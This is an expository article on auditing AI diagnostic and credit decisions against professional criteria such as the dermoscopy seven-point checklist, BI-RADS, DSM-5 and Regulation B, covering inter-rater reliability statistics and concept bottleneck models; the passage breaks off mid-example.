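# Auditing AI Decisions with Established Professional Criteria

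## Professional criteria and what it means to audit a decision with them

A criteria-based audit checks whether an AI system's decision rests on the grounds that the relevant profession recognises. Many professions already have agreed lists of such grounds. Radiologists describe a breast mass in a fixed vocabulary, US lenders give standard reasons when they refuse a loan, and lawyers argue over whether the conditions of a legal rule hold. Each item on such a list is a criterion, and the way the items combine into a verdict is a decision rule. People wrote these lists for other people to use, mostly without considering machines. The lists interest auditors of AI because a neural network has no such list. It learns a mathematical relationship between input and output from examples, and nobody chooses what that relationship will depend on.

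For example, a dermatologist can score a mole on the seven-point checklist after examining it through a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* uses a version with three major criteria worth two points each: an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and an atypical vascular pattern. Four minor criteria are worth one point each: irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular pigmentation, and regression structures (areas where part of the lesion has faded or scarred). A total of three or more points indicates melanoma, and a lower total indicates a naevus, an ordinary mole.

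Suppose a mole shows only a blue-white veil and irregular dots. The veil scores two points and the dots one, and a total of three counts as melanoma on the checklist. Without the dots, the mole would score two and count as benign. A later revision of the checklist keeps the same seven criteria and changes only the decision rule, lowering the threshold for cutting a mole out to one point. Under that version, this mole would be removed with or without the dots.

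Suppose an image classifier labels the same mole "melanoma". Its output agrees with the checklist, but that is weak evidence of how the classifier reached it. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that learns to detect the marks surgeons draw on the skin, rather than anything about the lesion. Such a system would do well wherever doctors had already marked the suspicious moles. Liu and colleagues class a correct output from a plainly flawed process as an error, because it signals a high risk of future errors. The classifier's verdict rests on the checklist only if the classifier detects the veil and the dots and its verdict depends on them, so that it would give the same mole a lower melanoma score without them.

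### Who writes the criteria, and how they combine

Researchers developed the seven-point checklist retrospectively from lesions with a known diagnosis, and their lead author and colleagues later lowered its threshold in a further study. Breast imaging has a more formal arrangement, in which the American College of Radiology (ACR) owns the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) and a standing committee oversees its updates. Hudnall interviews the committee's chair in *Access on the Go*. The ACR released the current edition, v2025, in December 2025. It follows an atlas published in 2013.

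BI-RADS has two layers, a lexicon for describing findings and a set of assessment categories. The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) allows four terms for the margin of a mass (circumscribed, obscured, indistinct, spiculated) and defines each. A circumscribed margin, for example, is sharply demarcated along at least 75% of its length. There are similar lists of terms for shape, density and calcifications. Each assessment category has a likelihood of cancer and a recommended next step. Category 3 covers likelihoods up to 2% and leads to a follow-up at six months or continued surveillance; category 5 starts at 95% and leads to a biopsy. According to *BI-RADS v2025*, a review of the new edition by Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), the final category depends on the combination of margin, internal features, associated findings and clinical context. No formula converts the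 lexicon terms into a category, so an auditor cannot recompute a BI-RADS category the way they can recompute a seven-point score.

The criteria also change between editions. On mammograms, masses that radiologists used to call "microlobulated" now count as having indistinct margins. A solitary dilated duct, which earlier editions generally placed in category 4A (low suspicion, but enough for a biopsy), may now count as benign if the patient has no symptoms and the images show nothing else suspicious. An auditor who uses the current manual to check a model trained on older reports has to translate the labels first, or some of the apparent errors will be differences between editions.

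Psychiatry's manual, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), states explicit rules. As *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* summarises them, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms, every day or almost every day for two weeks, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. Nine symptoms yield 256 combinations of five or more, and 29 of these contain neither of those two symptoms, which leaves 227 ways to qualify. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* gives the same figure and cites a sample of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients in whom 170 of the 227 combinations appeared. Two patients with the diagnosis may have only one item in common, and since a single item covers both insomnia and sleeping too much, they may not share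 any complaint. An audit of a "depression" verdict therefore has to establish which symptoms it was based on, not just that the patient met the criteria.

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the manual and now revises it piecemeal. Anyone may propose a change to the current text, DSM-5-TR. According to the association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*, a steering committee reviews the evidence, the public can comment on proposals with enough support, and the association's board decides. Its *Updates to DSM-5-TR Criteria and Text* lists a batch of changes every September from 2022 to 2025. Larger changes may follow, as *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a proposed structure that would record biological markers and social circumstances alongside the diagnosis.

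Lenders' lists, unlike medical ones, name grounds only for refusal. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for turning an applicant down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011 (*Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, Federal Register, 2011). The main sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has 23 named reasons, among them "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", and a line for anything else. The list is illustrative, and lenders should add the reasons they commonly use. It contains no decision rule, and each lender uses its own, whether a scorecard, a loan officer's judgement or a mixture. The CFPB revises the regulation by formal rulemaking. The latest revision is effective from July 2026, and none of the three changes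 that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns refusal notices.

In law, legislatures write many of the rules and courts make others, and each new judgment may adjust what a condition covers. Usually all the conditions must hold. A claim in negligence needs a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage, and a claimant who proves only three of the four loses. Many welfare-benefit rules have the same form. Unlike the seven-point checklist, where a veil can make up for missing streaks, these rules don't let one condition make up for another. This matters for audits because a model that ignores one condition will still give the right answer in every case where that condition is met, which may be most of the cases in an ordinary collection.

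Criteria do not transfer well from one profession to another, even when the subject is the same. *The DSM in Litigation and Legislation* describes *State v. Galloway*, in which the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the DSM's label does not determine whether a defendant has a mental disease or defect for the defence of diminished capacity. An auditor of a system that advises on criminal responsibility would need to use the legal test and treat the psychiatric criteria as, at most, evidence under it.

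### Standards for a case and checklists for a study

Medical researchers have also produced checklists with "AI" in their names. These govern how researchers write up a study, although they look like obvious material for an audit. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which updates a 2015 guideline, covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials and extends the general CONSORT guideline of 2010. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published it in September 2020 as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. The 30-item *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced the 2010 guideline.

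The standard for judging a single decision has to come from the lists that professionals use on single cases. A radiologist fills in BI-RADS once per examination and a lender fills in its refusal form once per applicant, but researchers fill in STARD-AI once per paper. A completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes items on whether the title or abstract identifies the study as one of AI-centred diagnostic accuracy, what the test is for, and what the hypotheses were. Such items don't explain why one woman's mammogram went into category 4, and a paper about the classifier that had learned to spot surgeons' skin marks could satisfy all of them. Study checklists still give an auditor some modest help. CONSORT-AI, for instance, makes an analysis of error cases a minimum requirement, and error cases are a sensible place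 to start looking for such marks.

### What an audit can ask

An auditor can use the checklist to test whether the classifier judged each criterion correctly, whether its verdict on the mole follows from those judgements, and whether it actually used them to reach that verdict.

To check the individual judgements, the auditor compares the model's finding on a criterion, such as the blue-white veil, with what dermatologists see in the same image. This requires that the model report a finding on that criterion and that dermatologists agree well enough to serve as the reference. To check whether the verdict follows, the auditor applies the profession's decision rule to the model's own findings. For the seven-point checklist, this means adding up the points for those findings. For BI-RADS, the auditor can only look for combinations of findings and category that a radiologist would not defend,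 such as a spiculated mass classed as benign with no surgical scar to explain it.

Whether the model used a criterion is a question about cause and effect, so the auditor has to intervene rather than rely on a finished report. One way is to remove the veil from the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the model's design allows it, the auditor can also correct the model's predicted value for the veil and see whether the diagnosis changes.

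A model can pass on some of these points and fail on others. For example, a developer could take the classifier that relies on skin marks and add a second component that fills in the checklist. The component correctly finds the veil and the dots, the total is three, and the rule prescribes a verdict of melanoma, but the classifier based that verdict on the ink. Conversely, a model could base its verdict on the checklist but mistake a reflection for a veil, and so classify a harmless mole as melanoma even though it added up the points correctly.

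*Aligning Human Knowledge with Visual Concepts Towards Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that scores a skin image on asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, texture and pattern, then computes the diagnosis as a weighted sum of the scores. It classified 90.0% of images correctly on a public dermoscopy benchmark, against 89.0% for the best conventional network in the comparison. The weighted sum guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the scores, but not that the scores mean what their names suggest. Nobody had labelled the individual images for asymmetry. The team asked GPT-4, a language model, what each kind of lesion typically looks like, and training treated every melanoma as an example of the typical melanoma description, even if it was symmetrical. The "asymmetry" score could therefore have come to track whatever distinguished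 the melanomas in that collection.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what the model's output depended on. A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. Most dermatologists would accept an explanation that cited the mole's veil and dots, but it would be unfaithful if the output had depended on ink. Many common tools produce explanations after the fact by analysing a trained model, and Gao and colleagues warn that these may not reflect the model's true reasoning. US credit law comes close to requiring faithfulness. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

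### Why borrow a profession's criteria, and why hesitate

The first reason to audit a model with professional criteria, rather than in whatever terms fit the model best, is that the criteria have a shared meaning. When a model classifies a margin as circumscribed, the developer, the radiologist and a regulator can all look up the 75% rule and dispute the same claim.

Professions have also tested many of their criteria against outcomes. Minichetti and colleagues cite studies of breast MRI in which biopsies found cancer in 2.5% to 14.2% of category 4A findings, 21.4% to 41.2% of 4B and 77.2% to 83.3% of 4C. These rates mostly match the BI-RADS ranges of 2% to 10%, 10% to 50% and 50% to 95%, though some 4A results were above the range. A vocabulary that an engineer invents for one model has no such record. It also has no legal standing. By contrast, a lender that properly uses the CFPB's sample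 form meets its duty to state reasons, and a court will decide a claim on the conditions of the legal rule, whatever else a model found predictive.

Professionals do not apply their own criteria reliably, which is a reason to hesitate before using those criteria to audit a model. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a lesion has a blue-white veil, a model's disagreement with either of them proves little. A revision of BI-RADS merged "microlobulated" into "indistinct" partly to reduce this kind of variation between readers.

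The lists are also incomplete. *Seven-point checklist for dermatoscopy* reports a study that followed 688 people at raised risk of melanoma over ten years. It found 127 melanomas, of which only 79 (62%) reached the checklist's standard threshold of three points. This was a hard test of the checklist, because the melanomas were mostly early tumours in closely monitored patients, and a lower threshold would have caught some of the other 48. Still, an auditor who applied the standard threshold strictly would have marked a model wrong for correctly flagging those 48. The 2025 edition of BI-RADS dropped the term "developing asymmetry" because its descriptors no longer record change over time, yet a new or growing asymmetry is as suspicious as before. A model that compares this year's mammogram with last year's is doing what a good radiologist does, but no descriptor covers the change it finds.

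The remaining concern is mere compliance, where the criteria appear in the output but play no part in the decision. Human lenders could do this long before AI, and the CFPB's appendix addresses it. A lender that considers references from banks but disregards those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the nearest box on the form, "insufficient credit references". An auditor who sees only the completed form cannot tell which reason is true.

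## How consistently professionals apply their own criteria

Auditors can check a model against a professional's findings, but a second professional will often disagree with those findings. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which professionals agree when they independently apply the same criterion to the same case. Researchers have measured it for many medical criteria by having several clinicians independently assess the same images, patients or written cases.

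### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two readers agree. But two readers who answered at random would also agree some of the time, and kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two dermatologists each check the same 100 moles for a blue-white veil. Both see a veil in 20 of the moles, neither does in 60, only the first does in 10, and only the second does in the other 10. They agree on 80% of the moles. Each reports a veil in 30% of them, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say yes for 9% of the moles (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no for 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

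Now suppose they look for a rarer feature. Both see it in 2 moles, neither sees it in 88, and each sees it in 5 where the other does not. They agree on 90% of the moles, but because both nearly always say no, they would agree on 87% by chance, so kappa falls to about 0.23.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, because the dermatologists agreed on only 2 of the 12 moles in which at least one of them saw the rare feature, compared with 20 of 40 for the veil. A model that never reported the rare feature would match either dermatologist on 93 of the 100 moles, more often than they match each other. An auditor who looked only at percentage agreement would therefore rate this model above a dermatologist,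 even though it never detects the feature.

Kappa can also be nearly the same when rates of complete agreement differ widely. *Independent Multicentre Validation of the ‘Six‐Point’ Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* reports how well pathologists agreed on features of precancerous tissue in the mouth. For one feature, abnormally dark cell nuclei, they agreed completely on 91% of cases, and kappa was 0.33. In an earlier study they had agreed completely on 49% of cases, and kappa was 0.32.

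Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic, differs clearly between the two studies, at 0.94 and 0.32. It estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to the raw percentage when a finding is very common or very rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends it when more than about 60% of cases have the same outcome. However, AC1 would be 0.89 for the two dermatologists on the rare feature, even though they agreed on only 2 of the 12 moles where either saw it. An auditor does best to publish the full table of counts, so that anyone can calculate both statistics.

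Many medical scales have ordered grades, and confusing neighbouring grades is a smaller error than confusing the extremes. Weighted kappa accounts for this by counting neighbouring grades as partial agreement. In *Diagnostic performance and interobserver agreement of O-RADS US v2022*, for example, two sonographers sorted 282 ovarian masses into four risk categories. They chose the same category for 270 masses and neighbouring categories for the other 12. Ordinary kappa, calculated from the paper's table, is 0.94, and weighted kappa is 0.96.

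Researchers often use the intraclass correlation for measurements and for studies with many readers. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the readers. It has several versions, which give different results, and Geijer and colleagues urge researchers to state which one they used. An auditor who relies on one reader's labels needs the single-reader version, because the version for an average of several readers would overstate how reliable those labels are.

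### Reliability in psychiatry

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of field trials at 11 academic centres, the largest test of the DSM-5 criteria before publication. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Each then recorded the patient's symptoms on a computerised checklist. The trials included patients with several disorders or an unclear clinical presentation, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

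The team obtained reasonably precise kappas for 15 diagnoses in adults and 8 in children. Fourteen of these 23 kappas were 0.40 or higher. The table gives some of the 23, with the range across centres for diagnoses tested at more than one centre.

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range between centres |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66–0.72 |
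| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27–0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34–0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13–0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one centre |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.04–0.19 |

Major depression reached only 0.28 despite its explicit five-of-nine rule. The criteria had not changed from the previous edition, so unfamiliar wording cannot be the cause. Regier and colleagues point to the variety of patients who meet the criteria and the other disorders many of them have. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and an alcohol problem in the same patient, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They would agree on PTSD and disagree on the rest, even if they noted the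 same symptoms.

Patients may also tell two interviewers different things, which lowers kappa even if neither clinician misapplies a criterion. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, removed this source of variation by using written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose up to two of nine cases each under ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. Agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle missing ratings) of 0.48, and two doctors chose the same diagnosis for a case about 55% of the time. The researchers had not told the doctors to work through the criteria one by one, so the result describes how doctors usually diagnose more than how reliable the criteria would be if followed strictly.

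Researchers use different standards to label these numbers, so the labels are a poor guide. Regier and colleagues call a kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 "good", but according to Boberg and colleagues, leading researchers in the 1970s considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory.

### Items and verdicts in medical imaging

In *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, 2003), 40 experienced dermoscopists assessed images of 108 lesions over the internet. Kappa for agreement on the verdict of the seven-point checklist for moles was 0.47. Kappa for the checklist's individual criteria ranged from 0.24 for irregular pigmentation to 0.46 for regression structures, with the blue-white veil at 0.33.

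Later studies found similar results. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) used 200 images and found a kappa of 0.35 for the veil. Across all 22 features, kappa ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks. *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera Álvarez, 2016) also reports poor agreement on most individual criteria.

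Agreement on BI-RADS descriptors varies just as widely. In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (2006), five radiologists described 94 breast lesions using the then-current edition. Kappa was 0.69 for the lesion's boundary on ultrasound but 0.29 for its echo pattern. It was 0.48 for the margin of a mass on mammograms and 0.18 for its density. Kappa for the final category was 0.28.

Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon*, tested the newer vocabulary for contrast-enhanced mammography, in which an injected dye shows a tumour's blood supply. Three radiologists read 462 lesions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 for the margin of an enhancing mass, 0.25 for the pattern within an enhancing asymmetry, and 0.36 for the final category.

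| Study | Readers | Kappa for individual items | Kappa for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argenziano and colleagues, seven-point checklist | 40 | 0.24–0.46 | 0.47 |
| *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* | 5 | 0.18–0.69 | 0.28 |
| Zarcaro and colleagues, contrast-enhanced mammography | 3 | 0.25–0.66 | 0.36 |

The checklist's verdict was slightly more reliable than its most reliable item, which is possible because the verdict comes from adding up points. One dermatologist may find a veil and irregular dots, while another finds an atypical pigment network and irregular streaks in the same mole. Both count three points and conclude melanoma. An auditor who compared only their verdicts would not see that they disagreed about every reason.

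In the BI-RADS studies, radiologists agreed more on most descriptors than on the final category. No formula determines the category, so two radiologists can describe a mass identically and still judge its risk differently. The gap also comes partly from the unweighted kappa that Zarcaro and colleagues used, which counts any two different categories as complete disagreement, however close they are.

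Measured agreement depends heavily on which readers take part. *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound* compares six examiners' assessments of salivary-gland tumours. Their overall kappa for whether a tumour was malignant was 0.48, but it ranged from 0.31 to 0.94 between pairs of examiners. A study of only the best-matched pair would have reported almost perfect reliability.

Pathologists also disagree with one another, although researchers often treat the pathologist's report as the final answer when they test imaging criteria. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, kappa among experts was 0.70 overall, with 0.74 for naevi, 0.73 for invasive melanomas and 0.43 for non-invasive melanomas. The panel could not reach a majority on 33% of the thinnest invasive melanomas, compared with under 3.5% of thicker ones. Screening systems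 are meant to catch early tumours, so the reference diagnoses are least reliable for the cases that matter most in an audit of such a system.

Agreement is higher for knee X-rays. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on bony spurs and joint narrowing. In a Korean national survey reported in *The prevalence of and demographic factors associated with radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, two radiologists graded each knee, and their agreement (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 over four years.

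These measurements all come from medicine, and an auditor cannot assume that lenders or lawyers agree to the same extent. Several reasons on a lender's refusal form, such as length of employment or a bankruptcy, are facts in a file that two underwriters should read alike. The underwriters may still differ over which facts were the principal reasons for a refusal, and a lender could measure how often by giving both the same files. Legal conditions such as breach of duty need more judgement. A court's finding settles the matter for the parties and so gives an auditor an authoritative label, but another judge might have decided differently on the same facts.

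### How reader error limits a model's score

Suppose an auditor marks a model against one dermatologist's answers to a yes/no item, and two such dermatologists agree 80% of the time. Assume that each is right with the same probability p and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80

Assuming the dermatologists are right more often than not, each is right in about 89% of cases and wrong in about 11%. A model that was always right would differ from the dermatologist in that 11% of cases, so the auditor would record it as about 89% correct. A model as accurate as the dermatologists, with independent errors, would score about 80%.

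Disagreement is more common when the auditor wants every item to match. If the same 11% error rate applies to each of seven items, and the errors are independent, a perfect model matches the dermatologist's whole checklist in 0.89⁷ of cases, or about 44%. It matches the verdict more often, because many errors leave the total on the same side of the threshold.

Real readers also make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the limit. When two readers disagree on a yes/no item, exactly one of them is wrong, so 20 disagreements in 100 cases mean 20 errors between them, or an average of 10 each. Shared mistakes add to that total but count as agreement. If a reflection resembling a veil fools both dermatologists on 10 other moles, they are right only 80% of the time on average, yet they still agree on 80% of the moles.

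A score well above the limit should make an auditor suspicious. If a dermatologist is wrong on 11% of moles and a model agrees with her on 97%, the model must be repeating her mistakes on at least 8% of moles, probably because it has learned her habits along with the criterion.

Published scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model's first choice of BI-RADS category matched the reference 28.5% of the time on average, with most errors in neighbouring categories. Some of this low agreement surely comes from the model, but some probably comes from the reference, since radiologists reading breast ultrasound reached a kappa of only 0.35 on the final category in *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*.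 Comparisons of explanations need the same caution, including the strong alignment between an AI's and dermatologists' explanations of melanoma reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024).

### Improving the reference

The most common remedy is adjudication, in which two readers label each case independently and a third person settles their disagreements. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Lower Harm Misleads* to prepare BI-RADS labels for breast ultrasound images. The two readers had eight and nine years' experience, and a senior reader with 16 years' experience decided each disputed label.

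In the example above, adjudication would help a great deal. If the third dermatologist is as accurate as the other two and makes independent errors, the final label is right about 96% of the time instead of 89%. A perfect model would then match all seven items in about 78% of moles instead of 43%.

But an adjudicator who sees only the disputed cases never sees those where both readers made the same mistake. The procedure can also add its own bias. In the Korean knee survey, a third radiologist stepped in only when the two grades differed by more than one step. When they differed by one step, the survey recorded the higher, more severe grade.

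The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knees, also had experts settle disagreements between its readers, according to *Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis*. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), researchers scored 51 people's answers against the initiative's original labels and then against a new, independent radiologist standard. Without AI help, participants' accuracy was 60.4% on the original labels and 78.4% on the new standard.

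That comparison makes the new standard look better than it should, because the researchers kept only the 27 unambiguous images, and 21 of those belonged to one class. Anyone who always gave the more common answer would have scored 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this by averaging the success rates for the two classes, still rose from 60.4% to 76.4%. Dropping the ambiguous images probably explains part of that rise, but the same answers scored much higher or lower depending on the labels used.

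Another remedy is to use more readers and take the majority's answer. Individual errors tend to cancel out if they point in different directions. In the study by Argenziano and colleagues, individual dermoscopists who assessed the overall pattern of a lesion detected 83.7% of melanomas on average, while the majority verdict detected all of them.

Errors do not cancel out when many readers of a case share a misconception. Boberg and colleagues wrote one of their cases to fit schizophrenia, but 41% of doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. In another schizophrenia case, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% chose schizophrenia. Assuming the researchers' own diagnosis was right, recruiting more doctors of the same kind would only have made the wrong diagnosis more certain to win the vote. More experienced doctors might not have helped either, since agreement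 did not differ significantly with years of practice.

The choice of panel can also affect the result. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study in which an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. It also mentions statistical methods, such as the Dawid–Skene model, that estimate each reader's error rate from the pattern of answers when the correct answers are unknown. The basic form of that model assumes readers err independently, so shared mistakes bias its estimates too.

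An auditor can also record the experts' disagreement instead of reducing it to one label. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that majority votes suppress disagreement. It recommends reporting agreement statistics with every dataset and discusses "soft" labels, which record how opinion was divided. If 38 of 40 dermatologists see a veil and the model does not, the model is very probably wrong, but if they split 21 to 19, the auditor can learn almost nothing from the model's answer. Of the remedies, this one reports expert opinion most faithfully and is probably the most useful for an audit, because it shows the auditor which cases have a clear answer under the criterion. It is also expensive, since each case needs many readers, and a clinic must still decide whether to remove a mole on which the experts are split.

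The last remedy is to improve the criteria. Zarcaro and colleagues call for more detailed definitions of the terms their readers agreed on least. Simpler questions can also help. In the study by Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues, kappa was 0.49 when dermatologists stated whether a lesion's structure was asymmetrical and 0.36 when they had to count the axes of asymmetry. However, kappa was only 0.23 and 0.18 for two recently described features that the team considered well defined. Boberg and colleagues also doubt that refining diagnostic criteria alone will be enough.

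Simplifying criteria can also discard useful information. The ultrasound study that found a kappa of 0.35 for the final BI-RADS category found 0.47 for category 4 as a whole, but only 0.22 to 0.34 for its subdivisions 4A, 4B and 4C. Merging the subdivisions would make radiologists look more consistent, but it would hide differences in cancer risk. In the 2006 study of 94 lesions, cancer was present in 6% of the readers' 4A assessments, 15% of 4B and 53% of 4C.

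### Agreement is not validity

A criterion is valid if it tracks the condition it is supposed to indicate. Readers can agree closely when they apply a criterion that is not valid. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which clinicians can measure reliably even though patients who have it do not all have the same disease. Agreement on a model's criteria therefore cannot show that they are good grounds for the decision.

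In the dermoscopy data, the 40 dermoscopists agreed best on vascular structures among the individual features in pattern analysis (kappa 0.50), but these structures were rarely visible in that collection and had no significant association with melanoma there. The dermoscopists agreed less on irregular dots or globules (kappa 0.34 on the seven-point checklist), although the odds that a lesion was a melanoma were about five times higher when a reader reported them.

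Judgments with low reliability can still be informative. The five radiologists in the 2006 study had a kappa of only 0.28 on the final BI-RADS category, yet the proportion of cancers rose with each step, to 91% in category 5. Regier and colleagues also argue that a diagnosis cannot be valid without being reliable, which is true at the extreme, since answers that vary at random carry no information about the patient.

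Researchers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss disagreement too quickly. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such studies and found that their conclusions often did not fit their estimates. In the study by Zarcaro and colleagues, the three readers detected similar shares of the cancers, between 88% and 91%, but correctly cleared 52%, 67% and 80% of the benign lesions, so one reader raised more than twice as many false alarms as another. The study still concludes that low agreement on the final category did not affect diagnostic performance. A model trained to imitate the most cautious reader would look badly calibrated to an auditor who used the least cautious reader as the reference.

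## Models built to decide through the criteria

A model can agree with dermatologists on every criterion and still base its verdict on something else. One remedy is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a value for each named criterion from the image, then computes its verdict from those values alone. The criteria are the "concepts", and they form a bottleneck because the second step receives no other information about the image.

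Researchers built such models to recognise faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that went straight from image to answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the design with modern networks and gave it its present name. The paper's medical example was grading knee X-rays.

### From image to criteria to verdict

The task was to grade osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using 36,369 records from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The team merged the two lowest grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. Their criteria were ten findings that radiologists had graded on each knee, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification.

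The model has two parts. An image network takes the X-ray and outputs ten numbers, one for each criterion. A much smaller network takes those numbers and outputs the grade. Developers can convert an ordinary network to this design by giving one of its layers exactly one unit per criterion and training each unit to match its criterion. Training requires X-rays for which radiologists have recorded both the criteria and the grade, but the trained model needs only the X-ray.

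Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A concept bottleneck model has a concept loss, which compares each predicted criterion with the radiologist's value, and a task loss, which compares the predicted grade with the radiologist's grade. For the knees, both losses used the squared difference.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses. In independent training, the image network learns to predict the criteria while the verdict network learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own values. The two parts meet only when the model is in use, and the verdict network then has to work with predicted values for the first time. In sequential training, the image network learns first, and the verdict network then learns from its predictions, so it can adapt to their typical errors. In joint training, both parts learn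 at once and minimise a combined loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the criteria matter in joint training. At zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer can represent anything, and at very high values it behaves like a sequentially trained one. In between, the image network can shift its version of a criterion away from the radiologists' if that makes the predicted grade more accurate. This makes joint training the riskiest of the three methods for an auditor who needs the model's "bone spurs" criterion to match what radiologists mean by the term.

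The team also tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the criteria.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequentially trained model matched the ordinary network using only about a quarter of the data. In the bird task, every version was less accurate than the ordinary network, though joint training closed most of the gap.

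Another experiment tested whether the bottleneck protects a model from misleading backgrounds. The team pasted birds of each species onto one kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in several species, and therefore against several backgrounds, so the background doesn't predict it well. A bottleneck might protect a mole classifier from surgeons' ink in the same way. But if surgeons tend to mark moles that have a blue-white veil, the network could learn to predict the veil from the ink, and the bottleneck would not help.

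### What a correction does

A correction replaces a model's predicted value for a criterion with the true one. The verdict network then computes a new verdict, and the difference between the two verdicts shows how much the original depended on the predicted value.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear verdict layer, which multiplies each criterion by a weight and adds up the results. The seven-point checklist for moles already has this form. Take four of its criteria, and suppose the model finds no trace of the other three. The checklist's points serve as the weights, and subtracting 2.5 makes the score positive at the standard threshold:

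score = 2 × veil + 2 × pigment network + 1 × dots + 1 × streaks − 2.5

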